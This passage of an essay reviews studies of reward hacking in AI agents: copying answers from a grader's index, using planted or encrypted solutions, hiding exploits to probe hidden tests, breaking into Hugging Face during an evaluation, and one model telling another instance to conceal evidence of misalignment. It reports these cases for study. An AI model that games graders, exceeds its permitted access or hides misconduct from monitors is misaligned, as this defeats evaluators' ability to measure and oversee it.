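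This result is partly true by construction, since an agent can't deliberately match a wrong answer it hasn't seen. It is still useful because it shows that seeing the tests also helped the agents on the original, solvable problems, where they did worse when the tests were hidden and read-only access restored their performance. Similarly, allowing several submissions with feedback raised both the average success rate on solvable problems, from 80% to 83%, and the cheating rate on contradictory ones, from 33% to 38%. This change gave the agents both more information and more attempts, as on Twitter.

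Sometimes developers can remove the dangerous knowledge with almost no downside. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested agents on tasks they could complete honestly. In one, an agent had to search a 50-megabyte log for certain records, which takes about eight steps. o3 listed the files in its workspace, found an index meant for the grader, and copied the answers in two steps. When Thaman removed the folder containing the index, o3 solved the task honestly.

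Across thirteen models, a set of such changes reduced the rate of exploits from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success hardly changed (83.2% before and 82.8% after). Restricting file access alone accounted for a 37% reduction. Some other changes, such as stricter checks, made cheating harder without withholding information from the agent. An honest agent needs information from unit tests but not from the grader's index, which is probably why removing the index did no harm.

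Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, varied how hard a shortcut was to find across six levels. They planted the solutions to text-based puzzles in a simulated file system. At the easiest level, the instructions told the agent where the solution was. At harder levels the file lay among decoys in deeper folders, and at the hardest it was also encrypted, with the key in another folder. Agents used the shortcut less often as it became harder to find and use.

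The goal and the shortcut were the same throughout, so this comes about as close to the lever problem as any of these experiments. But the levels differ in more than knowledge. Decrypting a file takes skill and effort, and an agent whose instructions give a file's location might reasonably take that as an invitation to read it. (This is an inference.) The instructions in the main tests also didn't forbid agents to read other files, and Roth and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may open one out of curiosity.

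They also let three models play ten games of the word puzzle *Wordle* in a row while remembering earlier games. The models often played several games before they found the file with the answer. Once a model had used the file, it almost always used it again. The lever agent would do the same, because it would not forget what it had discovered. However, some runs may have been more prone to cheating from the start, which would also make a second hack more likely after a first. Two other models never used the file in this setup.

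Agents can also cheat more when they know less about the scorer. Thaman linked tasks into chains of up to seven steps and found that exploits rose sharply at five steps. In every task family, the fifth step was the first whose result the agent couldn't check, because the grader used hidden data. Thaman thinks this uncertainty explains the rise, because an agent that can't tell whether honest work will pass has more reason to look for a shortcut. Longer chains differ in other ways too, so the experiment doesn't isolate this cause.

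### Abler models that cheat less

In Thaman's results, the most successful models don't exploit the most loopholes, though we would expect them to if capability were enough to make a nearly aligned agent more harmful. Here are seven of the thirteen models, ordered by success on the tasks. The harder versions of the tasks have the same loopholes but take more work to complete honestly.

| Model | Tasks solved | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, harder tasks |
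|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 were almost equally successful, but only o3 exploited the standard tasks. Across all thirteen models, the correlation between success and exploit rate is only about 0.26. (This calculation isn't in the paper.)

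Training seems to matter more. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share an architecture and initial training data. Developers then trained V3 mainly on examples to imitate and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. R1-Zero's exploit rate was more than twenty times as high, and the gap appeared in all four families of tasks. The two models presumably started with much the same knowledge of the world, so the difference probably comes from what their later training rewarded or taught them to look for. Thaman cautions that their later training differed in several respects, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

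Exploit rates rose on the harder tasks for all thirteen models, including those that had never cheated on the standard tasks. The lever problem suggests why. A harder task lowers the score an agent can expect from honest work, so the agent must give the harm more weight to play safe. For illustration, if the safe action were worth 2 instead of 5, the required weight would rise from 0.21 to 0.26, and an agent with a weight of 0.23 would start to pull the lever. A low exploit rate on easy tasks therefore doesn't guarantee a low rate on harder ones, even if the agent learns nothing new.

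Roth and colleagues also found more hacking on harder puzzles, whereas Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on easier coding problems. The two results may be compatible. Roth and colleagues made the puzzle harder and left the shortcut in place. In a complicated software project, the shortcut itself may get harder along with the task. (This is an inference.)

Hacking was also only loosely related to capability across the twelve models in Roth and colleagues' main comparison. Claude Sonnet 4.6 won the most games without hacking and used a planted shortcut in only 9.5% of its runs. GLM-5.1 came second in honest wins but hacked in 25.9%. The correlation between honest wins and hacking, again calculated from the published figures, is about 0.33 for all twelve models and about 0.08 without the weakest one. How a model handled one kind of shortcut also didn't predict how it handled another.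 GPT-5.4, for example, never read a hidden solution but exploited planted bugs in 28% of its runs.

In two other studies, more capable models did better. *SpecBench* (2026) compares coding agents' scores on visible tests with their scores on held-out tests of the same software. Nearly all the agents did well on the visible tests, but weaker models did much worse on the held-out ones. The gap shrank as general capability increased, though it never disappeared. The paper attributes this to stronger models being better at working out what the tests and the specification are meant to require.

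This is a case of knowledge narrowing the distance between the proxy and the goal. A model that understands what the software is for can satisfy the visible tests by building it properly, so it has less use for a brittle imitation. But the gap may not always reflect a choice. A weak model might write the best code it can, pass the simple visible tests, and fail the others because it can't do any better. (This is an inference.)

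*EvilGenie* (2025) reports that Anthropic's reasoning models cheated less on programming problems as they became more capable. o4-mini and GPT-5, in contrast, cheated at a higher rate on ambiguous problems. The rates on ambiguous problems are uncertain because there were only nine of them, compared with 145 unambiguous ones. The study found no significant trend over time. It also raises the possibility that cheating is moving to harder tasks rather than declining, which would fit Thaman's results.

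Most of these comparisons are between models that differ in knowledge, search ability, training and developer all at once. They show that more capable models do not always cheat more, but a model that knows more and cheats less may have a better proxy. Only the experiments that keep the same model and change what it can see provide much evidence about the effect of knowledge by itself.

### When cheating obscures capability

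Cheating can make it hard to say how capable a model is in the first place. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR tries to estimate a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes half the time. The model's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup, and the estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted those attempts:

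| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | – |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that this puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Counting cheating as success makes the estimate at least 24 times as long. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

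None of these figures shows that capability caused the cheating. METR tested one model and varied only the scoring rule, and it notes that the wording of the tasks and prompts can also affect how often a model cheats. The failure is again mostly causal Goodhart.

The methods are relevant to knowledge, though. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The agents that Zhong and colleagues tested had almost no way to cheat once the tests were hidden, but hiding a scorer works only if the agent can't find it. In August 2026, METR reported something similar about a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. Their main aim seemed to be to understand how the scorer worked, rather than to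 steal the answers.

METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehavior was overt enough for OpenAI to catch and report, since this suggests that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. But METR said it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. In one incident OpenAI shared, the model tried to instruct another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment. So when a more capable model appears to cheat less, evaluators need to know whether it has stopped looking for loopholes or learned to evade monitoring.
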